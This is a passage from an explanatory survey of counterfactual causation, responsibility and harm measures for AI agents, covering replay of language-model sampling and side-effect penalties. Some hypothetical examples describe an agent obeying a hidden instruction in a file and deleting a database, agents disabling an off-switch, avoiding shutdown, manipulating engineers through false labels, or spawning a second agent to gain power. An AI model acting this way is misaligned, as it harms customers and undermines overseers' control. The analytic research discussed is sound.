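Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that each of the two agents can be responsible as an individual. The proposed definition has three conditions:

1. The agent had control over its action.
2. The action caused the outcome, according to the counterfactual NESS definition.
3. The agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

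For current AI systems, Beckers treats an action as under the system's control if it resulted from the correct operation of its program. This requires much less than the voluntary choice that Porter and colleagues think AI systems lack. Responsibility in Beckers's sense is also weaker than blame, since an agent can be responsible for a good, bad or neutral outcome. The condition is hard to apply when an agent obeys a hidden instruction in a file, because the software runs as written but its developers are unlikely to call the result correct operation.

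Beckers rejects the Halpern–Pearl definition for the causal condition because of a variation on the prisoner case. Guard A loads a gun, guard B does not fire it, and guard C shoots the prisoner only because B did not fire. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts A's loading of the unused gun as part of a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded it and B had pulled the trigger. The counterfactual NESS definition avoids this result.

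The third condition refers to responsibility, so it has to be more exact to avoid circularity. Beckers considers two existing proposals. The philosophers Braham and van Hees hold an agent responsible if it failed to minimise the probability that its action would *cause* the outcome. Blameworthiness instead suggests asking whether the agent failed to minimise the probability that the outcome would *occur*.

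A bombing case separates the two. Two assassins each have a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second to make sure. The first assassin does nothing, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin seems clearly responsible, because turning on the second switch raised the probability of an explosion from 60 to 100 per cent.

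But the bomb's wiring includes a detonator that works only when the first switch is on and the second is off. Leaving the second switch off would therefore have had a 0.6 probability of being a cause of the explosion, whereas turning it on had only a 0.4 probability. By Braham and van Hees's condition, the second assassin made the right choice and is not responsible.

The opposite problem arises when two assassins shoot at the same moment, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither raises the probability of death, so neither is responsible under a test based on that probability. Beckers finds this unacceptable and combines the two tests. An agent meets the third condition if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. Both assassins are then responsible, as are two agents that each send a deletion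 request while certain that the other will do the same.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which differs from Chockler and Halpern's. It is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus *α* times any increase in the probability of causing it, where the user chooses the weight *α*. Suppose both agents send requests. The first expected the second to do so with probability 0.1, and the second expected the first to do so with probability 0.9. With *α* = 0.5, the first agent's degree is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the second's is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The number can exceed 1, so it is best used for comparison.

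This ranking agrees with a psychological study that Beckers cites. When either of two actions is enough to produce the outcome, people hold the agent that acted as usual more responsible than the one that acted unusually. When both actions are needed, people's judgment reverses, and so does the ranking given by Beckers's measure.

### Agents that act many times

An agent that acts repeatedly can lower its responsibility score by misbehaving more often. Suppose one agent sends the same deletion request twice, nobody else sends any, and the service carries out both together. Each request has a Chockler–Halpern degree of only 1/2, although the agent could have saved the data by sending neither.

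*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines decision processes in which several agents act over a series of steps and each sees only part of the situation. The current state and the agents' joint actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The paper translates these processes into structural causal models and proposes a definition of actual causation that accounts more explicitly for how one agent's action depends on another's. It argues that a measure of responsibility should consider how many actual causes an agent takes part in, and whether the agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility.

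An earlier paper from the same research group, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), examines ways to divide blame among agents for their poor joint performance. It finds that the Shapley value does not always give agents an incentive to perform better. The Banzhaf index, a related measure, can assign more total blame than the agents' joint failure warrants.

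A later paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), divides the effect of a single action into the part that passes through what agents did afterwards and the part that passes through changes in the environment. Suppose an agent wrongly labels a volume as unused. The effect passes through a second agent's decision if that agent reads the label and deletes the volume, and through the environment if an automatic clean-up job deletes it. The method uses the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents, and assigns the second part to individual features of the environment. This helps a developer decide whether to change how the second agent checks labels or how the clean-up job works.

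### Could the agent have prevented it?

Karimian and colleagues distinguish causing an outcome from having been able to prevent it. In their example, two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink, and a waiter serves it. If the waiter had not served it, one of the killers would have. A guard could have intervened but did not.

The waiter's action was a cause of the attempted murder, but the waiter could not have prevented it. The guard could have prevented it but did not cause it, because in this account doing nothing is never a cause. Together, the two killers caused it and could have prevented it. In the database case, an agent with a standby ready to replace it is like the waiter, and the supervisor is like the guard.

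Karimian and colleagues call a group *passively responsible* for an outcome if the group could have avoided it by using another strategy while everyone else kept to theirs. A strategy covers what an agent would do in every situation, so changing the waiter's strategy leaves in place the killer's plan to serve the drink if the waiter doesn't. The definition is close to a but-for test on whole strategies and has the same weakness. If two agents send simultaneous requests, neither is passively responsible alone, although the pair is.

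They also define *active responsibility*. A group has it if its strategy guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and another strategy could have avoided the outcome, at least with the others' cooperation. Each of the two agents is actively responsible for the loss, but so is an agent whose command arrives four seconds late, because its plan also guaranteed that the data would be gone.

Their combined notion requires a group to be passively responsible and to have caused the outcome. This works well for the killers, but it leaves nobody responsible for the loss when two agents make simultaneous requests. Each agent caused the loss but could not have prevented it alone. The pair could have prevented it, but does not count as a joint cause because each request was sufficient without the other.

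*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) measures how much of an outcome each agent could have prevented. For example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If it had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second a 0.6 chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so braking could have reduced it by only 0.88.

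To divide the 0.88, Mu and Najib use the Shapley value and assume that any car outside the group under consideration does its best to avoid a crash. If only the first car fails to brake, the probability of a crash is 0.6, and if only the second does, it is 0.2. The shares are:

First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. The calculation uses only the probability of a crash under each combination of strategies, so it would again give each agent half in the case of the late deletion command.

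## When the evidence can settle what would have happened otherwise

The calculation for the two cars started from known crash probabilities, and the tests of actual causation started from known equations. An investigator has to get both from evidence. Experiments can supply the probabilities, but even a perfect experiment may not determine the equations.

Suppose a provider runs thousands of maintenance jobs and tosses a coin to decide which ones an AI agent handles. Half of the agent's jobs fail, and so do half of the others. Let *A* be 1 if the agent handles a job, let *Y* be 1 if the job fails, and let *U* be an outside factor that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At least two models fit these results:

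No effect: *Y* = *U*
Constant effect: *Y* = *A* if *U* = 1, and *Y* = 1 − *A* if *U* = 0

The agent changes no job's outcome in the no-effect model, but in the constant-effect model it changes every job's outcome, causing half the jobs to fail and preventing the other half from failing. Both models predict a failure rate of one half with or without the agent, so comparing failure rates can't distinguish them, however many jobs the provider runs. Distinguishing them would require running the same job twice with the same value of *U*, once with the agent and once without.

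Counterfactuals are therefore *non-identifiable* in general, because two models can predict the same result for every such experiment but differ on what would have happened in a particular case. This problem affects the NESS and Halpern–Pearl tests as much as the but-for test. If the agent handled a job that failed, the agent is a cause under all three tests in the constant-effect model and under none of them in the no-effect model.

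### The probability of necessity

Data on failure rates can still narrow down the answer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the *probability of necessity*, or PN. Here it is the probability that a job would have succeeded without the agent, given that the agent handled it and it failed:

PN = P(*Y* would be 0 if *A* were 0 | *A* = 1 and *Y* = 1)

Let *p*₁ be the failure rate with the agent and *p*₀ the rate without it. If chance alone decided which jobs the agent handled, then

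max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions or data. When both rates are one half, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the experiment provides no information about the cause of any single failure.

If 6 per cent of jobs fail with the agent and 2 per cent fail without it, the lower bound is 0.04/0.06 = 2/3 and the upper bound is 1. We can see why by sorting 1,000 jobs by what would happen to each with and without the agent. The two columns of numbers show the extreme possibilities.

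| What would happen to the job | Agent prevents no failures | Agent prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 20 | 0 |
| Fails only with the agent | 40 | 60 |
| Fails only without the agent | 0 | 20 |
| Succeeds either way | 940 | 920 |
| Probability of necessity | 40/60 = 2/3 | 60/60 = 1 |

In both columns, 60 jobs fail with the agent and 20 without it, so the experiment can't show which column is right. The probability is exactly 2/3 if the agent never prevents a failure. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention".

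The assumption may be reasonable for a toxic chemical, but companies deploy maintenance agents because they expect them to prevent some failures. An operator who points this out weakens the agent's defence, because for given failure rates, the more failures the agent prevents, the more of the failures that did occur it must have caused. So 2/3 is best read as a minimum, before allowing for sampling error in the two rates. The minimum equals 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, so it exceeds one half whenever the agent more than doubles the failure rate, a threshold that courts have often used for other risks.

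An agent may have caused the harm even when the probability of necessity is low, because the measure is a probabilistic but-for test. If one command empties a volume and a second deletion command arrives four seconds later, the first command's probability of necessity is 0, because the second would have emptied the volume anyway. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the measure is too crude for cases with several stages, where the steps between cause and effect matter.

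### Adding other data

The bounds also depend on random assignment. If engineers give the agent the hardest jobs, its failure rate will be higher even if it does no harm. But records of what people chose can be useful alongside an experiment.

In an invented lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, Mr A chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not assigned it. The experiment alone puts the probability of necessity at at least 0.125. Records of patients who chose for themselves look even better for the manufacturer, with 2 deaths per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users.

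Together, the two sets of data support the opposite conclusion. According to the experiment, 14 in 1,000 people would die if nobody took the drug, which is 28 of the 2,000 people in the records. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died must have been killed by the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to get this result, but a provider could similarly combine a randomised trial of its agent with records of jobs where engineers chose whether to use it.

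Measuring more about each case can also narrow the range. Suppose the half-and-half experiment included equal numbers of jobs on old and new disks. On old disks, 90 per cent failed with the agent and 10 per cent without it, and on new disks the rates were reversed. The probability of necessity is now between 8/9 and 1 for a failure on an old disk, but still anywhere from 0 to 1 for a failure on a new one. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds from measurements of this kind, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using partial knowledge of which variables affect which.

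### Recording the randomness

A simulator can remove the difficulty if it records everything random. Programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that computes each one from a stored state, so restoring the state reproduces the numbers. If a simulator of maintenance jobs saved *U*, an engineer could rerun a failed job without the agent and with *U* unchanged. The job would fail again in the no-effect model and succeed in the constant-effect model. Pearl's first step is to infer the outside factors from what happened, but here the engineer could look them up.

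In principle, the same approach works for a language-model agent. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and a sampler picks one at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the model, its input, the sampling procedure, the state of the random generator and the details of the arithmetic fully determines the output. Some training methods use this to compare two decisions under the same later randomness, as Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) do in *Same Luck, Different Choice*.

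Repeating a run exactly is easier than working out what the same luck would have produced after a change. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, define this using a known method of sampling called *Gumbel-max*. Applied to text, it chooses each token in three steps:

1. For every possible token, draw a number *u* evenly from between 0 and 1 and compute the noise *g* = −log(−log *u*).
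2. Add *g* to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To get a counterfactual text, you change part of the input or output, let the model recompute its probabilities from there, and add the same noise as before.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, tried this on a story Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the new story diverged from the old one after a few tokens. With the original noise, it followed the old story word for word until the captain sighted the island. Maeve then wished for her lost love and got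 him back, so this ending depended on the captain's name even when the noise was the same.

The method needs the noise for each token, which a single random seed may not provide. If a change makes the text one token longer, every later token may get the noise originally used for a neighbouring token. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the generator's state at every token.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer the noise from the finished text when nobody stored it. Each token in the text must have had the highest total of model score and noise at its position, which restricts what the noise could have been. The paper's algorithm draws noise that meets this restriction and uses it to generate the counterfactual text. Many different draws would have produced the original text, so the result is a range of possible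 counterfactual texts with probabilities.

### Same probabilities, different answers

Gumbel-max is one of many sampling methods that give the same output probabilities. Another, *inverse transform sampling*, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each option and as long as that option's probability. It then draws a single number and picks the option whose stretch contains it. Oberst and Sontag show with a four-outcome example that the order of the stretches can change the counterfactual. With their numbers, suppose an agent chooses among four actions, and its probabilities depend on whether it has read a hidden instruction:

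| Action | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.25 | 0 |
| Delete | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overwrite | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Archive | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The agent read the instruction and deleted the database. If the stretches follow the order of the table, the number drawn was between 0.25 and 0.5. Without the instruction, a number in that range would have selected overwriting, so the customer would have lost the data anyway. If archiving comes before overwriting, the same number would have selected archiving, and the data would have survived. By the but-for test, the instruction therefore caused the loss only under the second ordering, although the order doesn't affect any probability.

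Gumbel-max gives a third answer. Without the instruction, the agent would still have deleted the database with probability 10/13, or about 0.77, and would otherwise have archived it. It would never have overwritten it, because Gumbel-max satisfies a condition that Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. The choice can switch to another option only if that option's probability grew by a larger factor than the chosen option's. Removing the instruction lowers the probability of overwriting and leaves the probability of deleting the same.

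Stability is appealing because it would be odd if a change that made overwriting less likely were the reason the agent overwrote. Ravfogel and colleagues add an argument based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of human choice. If a chooser adds independent noise of the same kind to each option's fixed score and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities when there are more than two options. They present this mainly as an appeal to precedent, and mention later work that found other stable mechanisms. Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

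The choice also affects who looks responsible. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. For the maintenance jobs, Gumbel-max would therefore give a probability of necessity of exactly 2/3, the lowest value the data allow. In the half-and-half case, it would imply that the agent never made a difference. An agent's operator would welcome both results, and no data on outcomes could show that either is wrong.

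If the investigator knows which sampler the agent used and has its saved state, there is a definite answer about what that software would have done, though it may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the options in a list. Without that knowledge, a precise answer depends partly on the modeller's assumptions. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own score. Bounds computed from data give a range, whereas their method gives a single estimate because it starts from a fully specified model, which has to be justified.

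### What defeats replay in practice

Replaying a real agent's run requires reproducing much more than the sampler. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between feeding the recorded text back to the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment in which it acted. Many logs contain only enough information to feed the text back.

A hosted model may give different outputs for the same prompt even at *temperature zero*, where the model always picks the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the tokens can depend on whether the server processes the prompt alone or in a batch with other requests. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these tiny differences spread through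 the model's layers until they change a token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the provider may also update the model without changing its name.

This problem shows up when an investigator reruns the case without changing anything. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds rarely differed, and that the differences were concentrated at a few token positions. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but greatly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Replay is therefore least reliable for close decisions, which are often the ones in dispute.

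Zhang recommends repeating identical runs to measure this background variation. For example, if 6 of 20 unchanged reruns keep the data, a single changed rerun that also keeps the data proves little. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that special numerical routines can make outputs bit-for-bit identical, but whoever runs the model has to install them.

Other people's reactions are harder to reproduce. Suppose the agent had asked the supervisor for permission before deleting the database. The log contains no reply, because the agent never asked. Hydari and Iqbal suggest replaying recorded responses from tools and other systems, which works as long as the agent keeps making the same requests. When the replay needs a response that isn't in the record, the gap is easy to spot, and the investigator can ask the supervisor or simulate a reply. Either way, the rest of the replay depends on a guess about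 what the supervisor would have done.

A missing source of information can be much harder to notice. Zhang proves that if the log omits something that influenced the agent, it may be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent clears a cache on half of all nights, guided by a status page that nobody logged, and every job succeeds. Perhaps clearing the cache saved the job each time and would have been harmless on the other nights. Or perhaps it made no difference each time and would have ruined the job on the other nights. The log would be the same in both cases.

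A replay that departs from the record at the same step every time suggests a missing input, although the investigator won't see this if the status page shows the same thing as before. Experts can sometimes find the missing input by examining individual counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag built a simulation of patients with sepsis and deliberately left blood glucose out of the model they learned from it. The model predicted that many patients who died would have lived under a new treatment policy, but that policy was worse than the old one. Comparing the counterfactual for one patient with the patient's chart showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

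A small change can also alter a replay so much that the result is weak evidence about the candidate cause. Chatzi and colleagues found that changing the name of Captain Lyra's ship added a rival captain and a battle to the story, even with the noise held fixed. By the but-for test, the ship's name caused the original ending, just as a routine backup job can cause a loss at an exact moment. An investigator can check for this by replaying the run with harmless edits. If renaming a file saves the data as often as removing the hidden instruction does, the replays give no reason to single out the instruction.

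When exact replay fails, an investigator can still run the original action and the alternative many times with fresh noise and compare how often the loss occurs under each. Tian and Pearl's bounds apply to these rates if each rerun starts from the conditions on the night. If the customer loses the data in 95 of 100 reruns with the original action and 5 of 100 with the alternative, the probability of necessity is at least 0.95, before allowing for sampling error. If the figures are 60 and 40, the probability could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and more reruns will not narrow that range.

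## Side effects and harm: what the AI's effects are measured against

Rerunning a night's events helps an investigator after a loss. A developer can make a similar comparison while training an agent, to teach it not to change more than its task requires. A *side effect* is an unnecessary change the agent makes, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

No designer can list every vase in advance. A more general method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the world departs from a *baseline*, the course of events with which we compare the actual one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

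*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable *β*, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking into the vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

The baseline is supposed to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. Each obvious baseline does this badly in some situations, and the agent then learns unwanted behaviour.

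### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works if nothing else in the environment changes, but otherwise it also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a *gridworld*, a small grid where an agent moves one square at a time. In their Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent that change. They call this *interference*. A maintenance agent with the same baseline would have a reason to stop customers from deleting their own files.

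We can exclude other people's changes by asking what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. In the Vase environment, however, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a departure from that baseline. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. An agent that earned a reward for copying a database off a failing disk would likewise have a reason to delete the copy afterward.

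The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay off if the agent did nothing more, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose that at midnight an agent schedules a deletion for 02:00. At midnight, the data are intact with or without the scheduling command. At 02:00 they disappear, but they would have disappeared even if the agent had skipped whatever it did at 01:59, so it is never penalized for the deletion.

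Krakovna and colleagues address this by comparing futures as well as present states. At each step, a simulator predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. It does this once from the actual state and once from the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action. Only the first of these *inaction rollouts* includes the deletion at 02:00, so the agent is penalized at midnight, when it schedules the command.

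### Measuring the difference

The designer must also choose the measure *d*. Krakovna and colleagues base theirs on *reachability*. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is the highest expected value of *γ*ᴺ that the agent could achieve, where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y* and *γ* is a number up to 1 that discounts slower routes.

One could penalise the agent according to how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But this *unreachability* measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of reachability over all possible states *x*:

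*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here |*S*| is the number of states. Suppose there are two volumes, each full or empty, and the agent can empty a volume but not refill it. If *γ* is 1, all four states are reachable while both volumes are full. Emptying one volume puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and emptying both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

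A third environment, Box, tests this difference. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple reinforcement-learning agents on each environment, tuning *β* separately for each penalty and averaging over 20 runs. With discounted relative reachability, the agents behaved as follows:

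| Environment | Starting state | Agent never acted | Agent skipped its latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase | Keeps the vase safe | Puts the vase back to break | Keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Leaves the box movable | Leaves the box movable | Leaves the box movable |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on Vase and 0.8 on Sushi, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. So the penalties caused most of the interference and all of the offsetting. The agent needed a penalty to behave well only on Box.

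Unreachability failed on Box with every baseline, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes and cannot restore the original position. It succeeded on Sushi even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never restore that state either, so the penalty was always at its maximum. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld.

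In another environment, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. An agent penalized only for lost options, measured against the never-acted baseline, disabled the switch. An agent also penalized for gained options, using discounted relative reachability, left the switch alone, though such a penalty also discourages improvements.

### When undoing an effect is right

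The stepwise baseline did best in these experiments, but Krakovna later argued against it. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, published under the name Vika (2020), she describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door stays open if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close it, even if strangers might walk in. Rollouts penalize the agent for the strangers when it opens the door, but closing the door does not cancel that penalty.

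In another example, an agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will coast through a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the agent stops it. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it stops later. By the time it reaches the light, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on and would probably be penalized for stopping. If the agent had never acted, the car would not have moved, so the never-acted baseline gives it a reason to stop.

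Some offsetting is therefore desirable, such as closing the door, which undoes something that was only a means to the task. Breaking the rescued vase undoes the task itself. Krakovna proposes returning to the never-acted baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the result. In Vase, the agent would keep earning rewards while the vase was intact, rather than earning a single reward for the rescue. If rewards are rare, the designer could instead restart the baseline each time the agent earns one.

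In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that if the reward for the finished state is large enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage in that state. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a reason to avoid being shut down. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna agreed that it is hard to specify all the later benefits of a task, and called restarting the baseline "a bit hacky".

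Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent compares its plan for a limited period with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then close the door on its way out, but would not try to reverse an old change that people had come to rely on. It would still miss effects that appeared after the period ended.

All of these proposals assume that doing nothing is safe and well defined. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent measured against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A gridworld has an action that does nothing, but a maintenance agent has no obvious equivalent. Doing nothing could mean issuing no command or asking the supervisor. It could also mean that the company never installed the agent, in which case an engineer might have done the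 job and made the same mistake. The designer has to decide which of these is the baseline.

Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person comes in to eat the sushi on one day in ten. The agent should let them eat it on that day and avoid destroying it on the other nine, so it needs to know what would have happened on this particular day. Krakovna fixes the simulator's random seed to solve this, which can't be done in the real world. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment, even ordinary actions can lead to a very different state. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow real damage.

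### Effects that pass through other people

An agent that works among people for months will influence much of what they do. If it is penalized for all the consequences of their actions, it has a reason to keep them from doing anything, a problem known as *clinginess*. But it can avoid the penalty for almost anything by getting people to do it if their actions are never counted.

One proposed test tries to separate the agent's own effects from other people's decisions:

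1. Predict everything that would happen if the agent carried out its whole plan.
2. For each step of the plan, run two simulations. The agent stops just after the step in one and just before it in the other. In both, people react to everything the agent did earlier, but not to the step itself.
3. List the effects that occur only in the simulation that includes the step.
4. Penalise those that also occur, at the same time, under the whole plan.

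Suppose the agent wrongly labels a volume as unused, and an engineer reads the label and deletes the volume. When we test the labelling step, the engineer has not reacted to the label in either simulation, so the data survive in both. When we test a later step, the engineer has seen the label in both, so the data are lost in both. The agent therefore receives no penalty for the deletion. If an automatic clean-up job deletes the volume instead, the data are lost only in the simulation with the label, and the agent does receive a penalty.

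The last step of the test protects plans that are safe when completed. If the agent detaches a disk and reattaches it a second later, stopping in between would cause an outage, but completing the plan avoids it.

The main objection is that the test permits manipulation. If the agent's reward would rise when the volume disappeared, the agent could deliberately mislabel the volume so that the engineer deletes it. Penalizing the agent for people's reactions might give it a reason to keep them from reacting, but preventing people from acting is itself a large effect, so the penalty could instead discourage undue influence. An engineer who deletes a volume under threat and one who deletes it after reading an honest report are both reacting to the agent, so telling manipulation from ordinary influence probably requires a judgment about what influence is acceptable.

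Delay is a problem for this test too, because it catches a late effect only if the simulations run far enough ahead and predict it correctly. Comparing against an agent that never acts is simpler but has another weakness, because people who saw a new agent do nothing would probably think it was broken and build a different one.

Naiff and Goel report that an agent penalized for gaining power can similarly avoid the penalty by building a second agent to gain the power instead, because the penalty covers only what the first agent itself can achieve. A penalty for *losing* abilities does not have this weakness.

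### Harm compared with a default

Relative reachability counts a lost option whether or not anyone valued it. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a useful measure probably cannot ignore what people value. Accounts of harm include what people value from the start, because they define harm by whether a particular person ended up worse off.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a *default action*, such as giving a patient no treatment. If *y* is the actual outcome, *y*′ is an outcome that the default might have produced, and *U* is how good an outcome is for the person, the harm is

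Σ P(*y*′ under the default | what happened) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*))

This calculation follows Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual and then measures the loss. Averaging the harm over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm before the action is taken.

In the main example Richens and colleagues give, half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive, but the researchers observe that doctors prefer Treatment 1.

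Their model gives each patient three independent characteristics. Half the patients would recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are fatally allergic to treatment 2. Anyone who dies on treatment 1 would also have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Ten per cent of all patients (0.5 × 0.2) would have recovered untreated but die on treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.1.

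As with the maintenance jobs, outcome rates alone could not show this difference. For either treatment, the rates are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of patients dying when they would have lived untreated.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

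1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they apply this to the same treatments and get different figures:

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
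| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

The 16 are patients who die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once, whereas Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment. Of the 20 patients whom treatment 2 kills, 10 would have recovered untreated and another 6 would have lived on treatment 1. The other 4 would have died whatever the doctor chose, so a but-for test would exclude them. A definition that handles preemption can include them, because the allergy killed them before the disease could.

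The two sets of figures suit different questions. A regulator deciding whether a drug is dangerous usually wants to know how many patients would have done better without it. The family of someone who died on treatment 1 may want to know whether treatment 2 would have saved that person. But it seems odd to count all 16 as harmed by treatment 1 if no doctor could have identified them in advance, since giving everyone treatment 2 would have saved no more lives.

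Both accounts need a default to separate harm from a failure to benefit. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but most people would not say Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues use having no clubs as the default. For a waiter who gets no tip, their default depends on whether the restaurant is in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, or in Europe. The default, like the contrast in the but-for test, has to be chosen separately from the formula.

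### Where the two accounts disagree

Richens and colleagues' basic definition of harm makes a but-for comparison with the default. If the default is doing nothing, the first deletion command does no harm under this definition when a second arrives four seconds later, because the second would have deleted the data anyway. For such cases they offer a *path-specific* version, which ignores chosen causal routes. If we ignore the route by which the first command kept the second from deleting anything, the customer would have kept the data without the first command, so the first command did harm.

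Beckers and colleagues object that the modeller can choose routes to get the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the route is part of the question, as it is when a statistician asks about a treatment's direct effect. They support this with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, she shoots Bob to save him from being tortured to death. Alice seems to harm Bob in the first story but not in the second. Since the equations are identical, something outside them must explain the difference.

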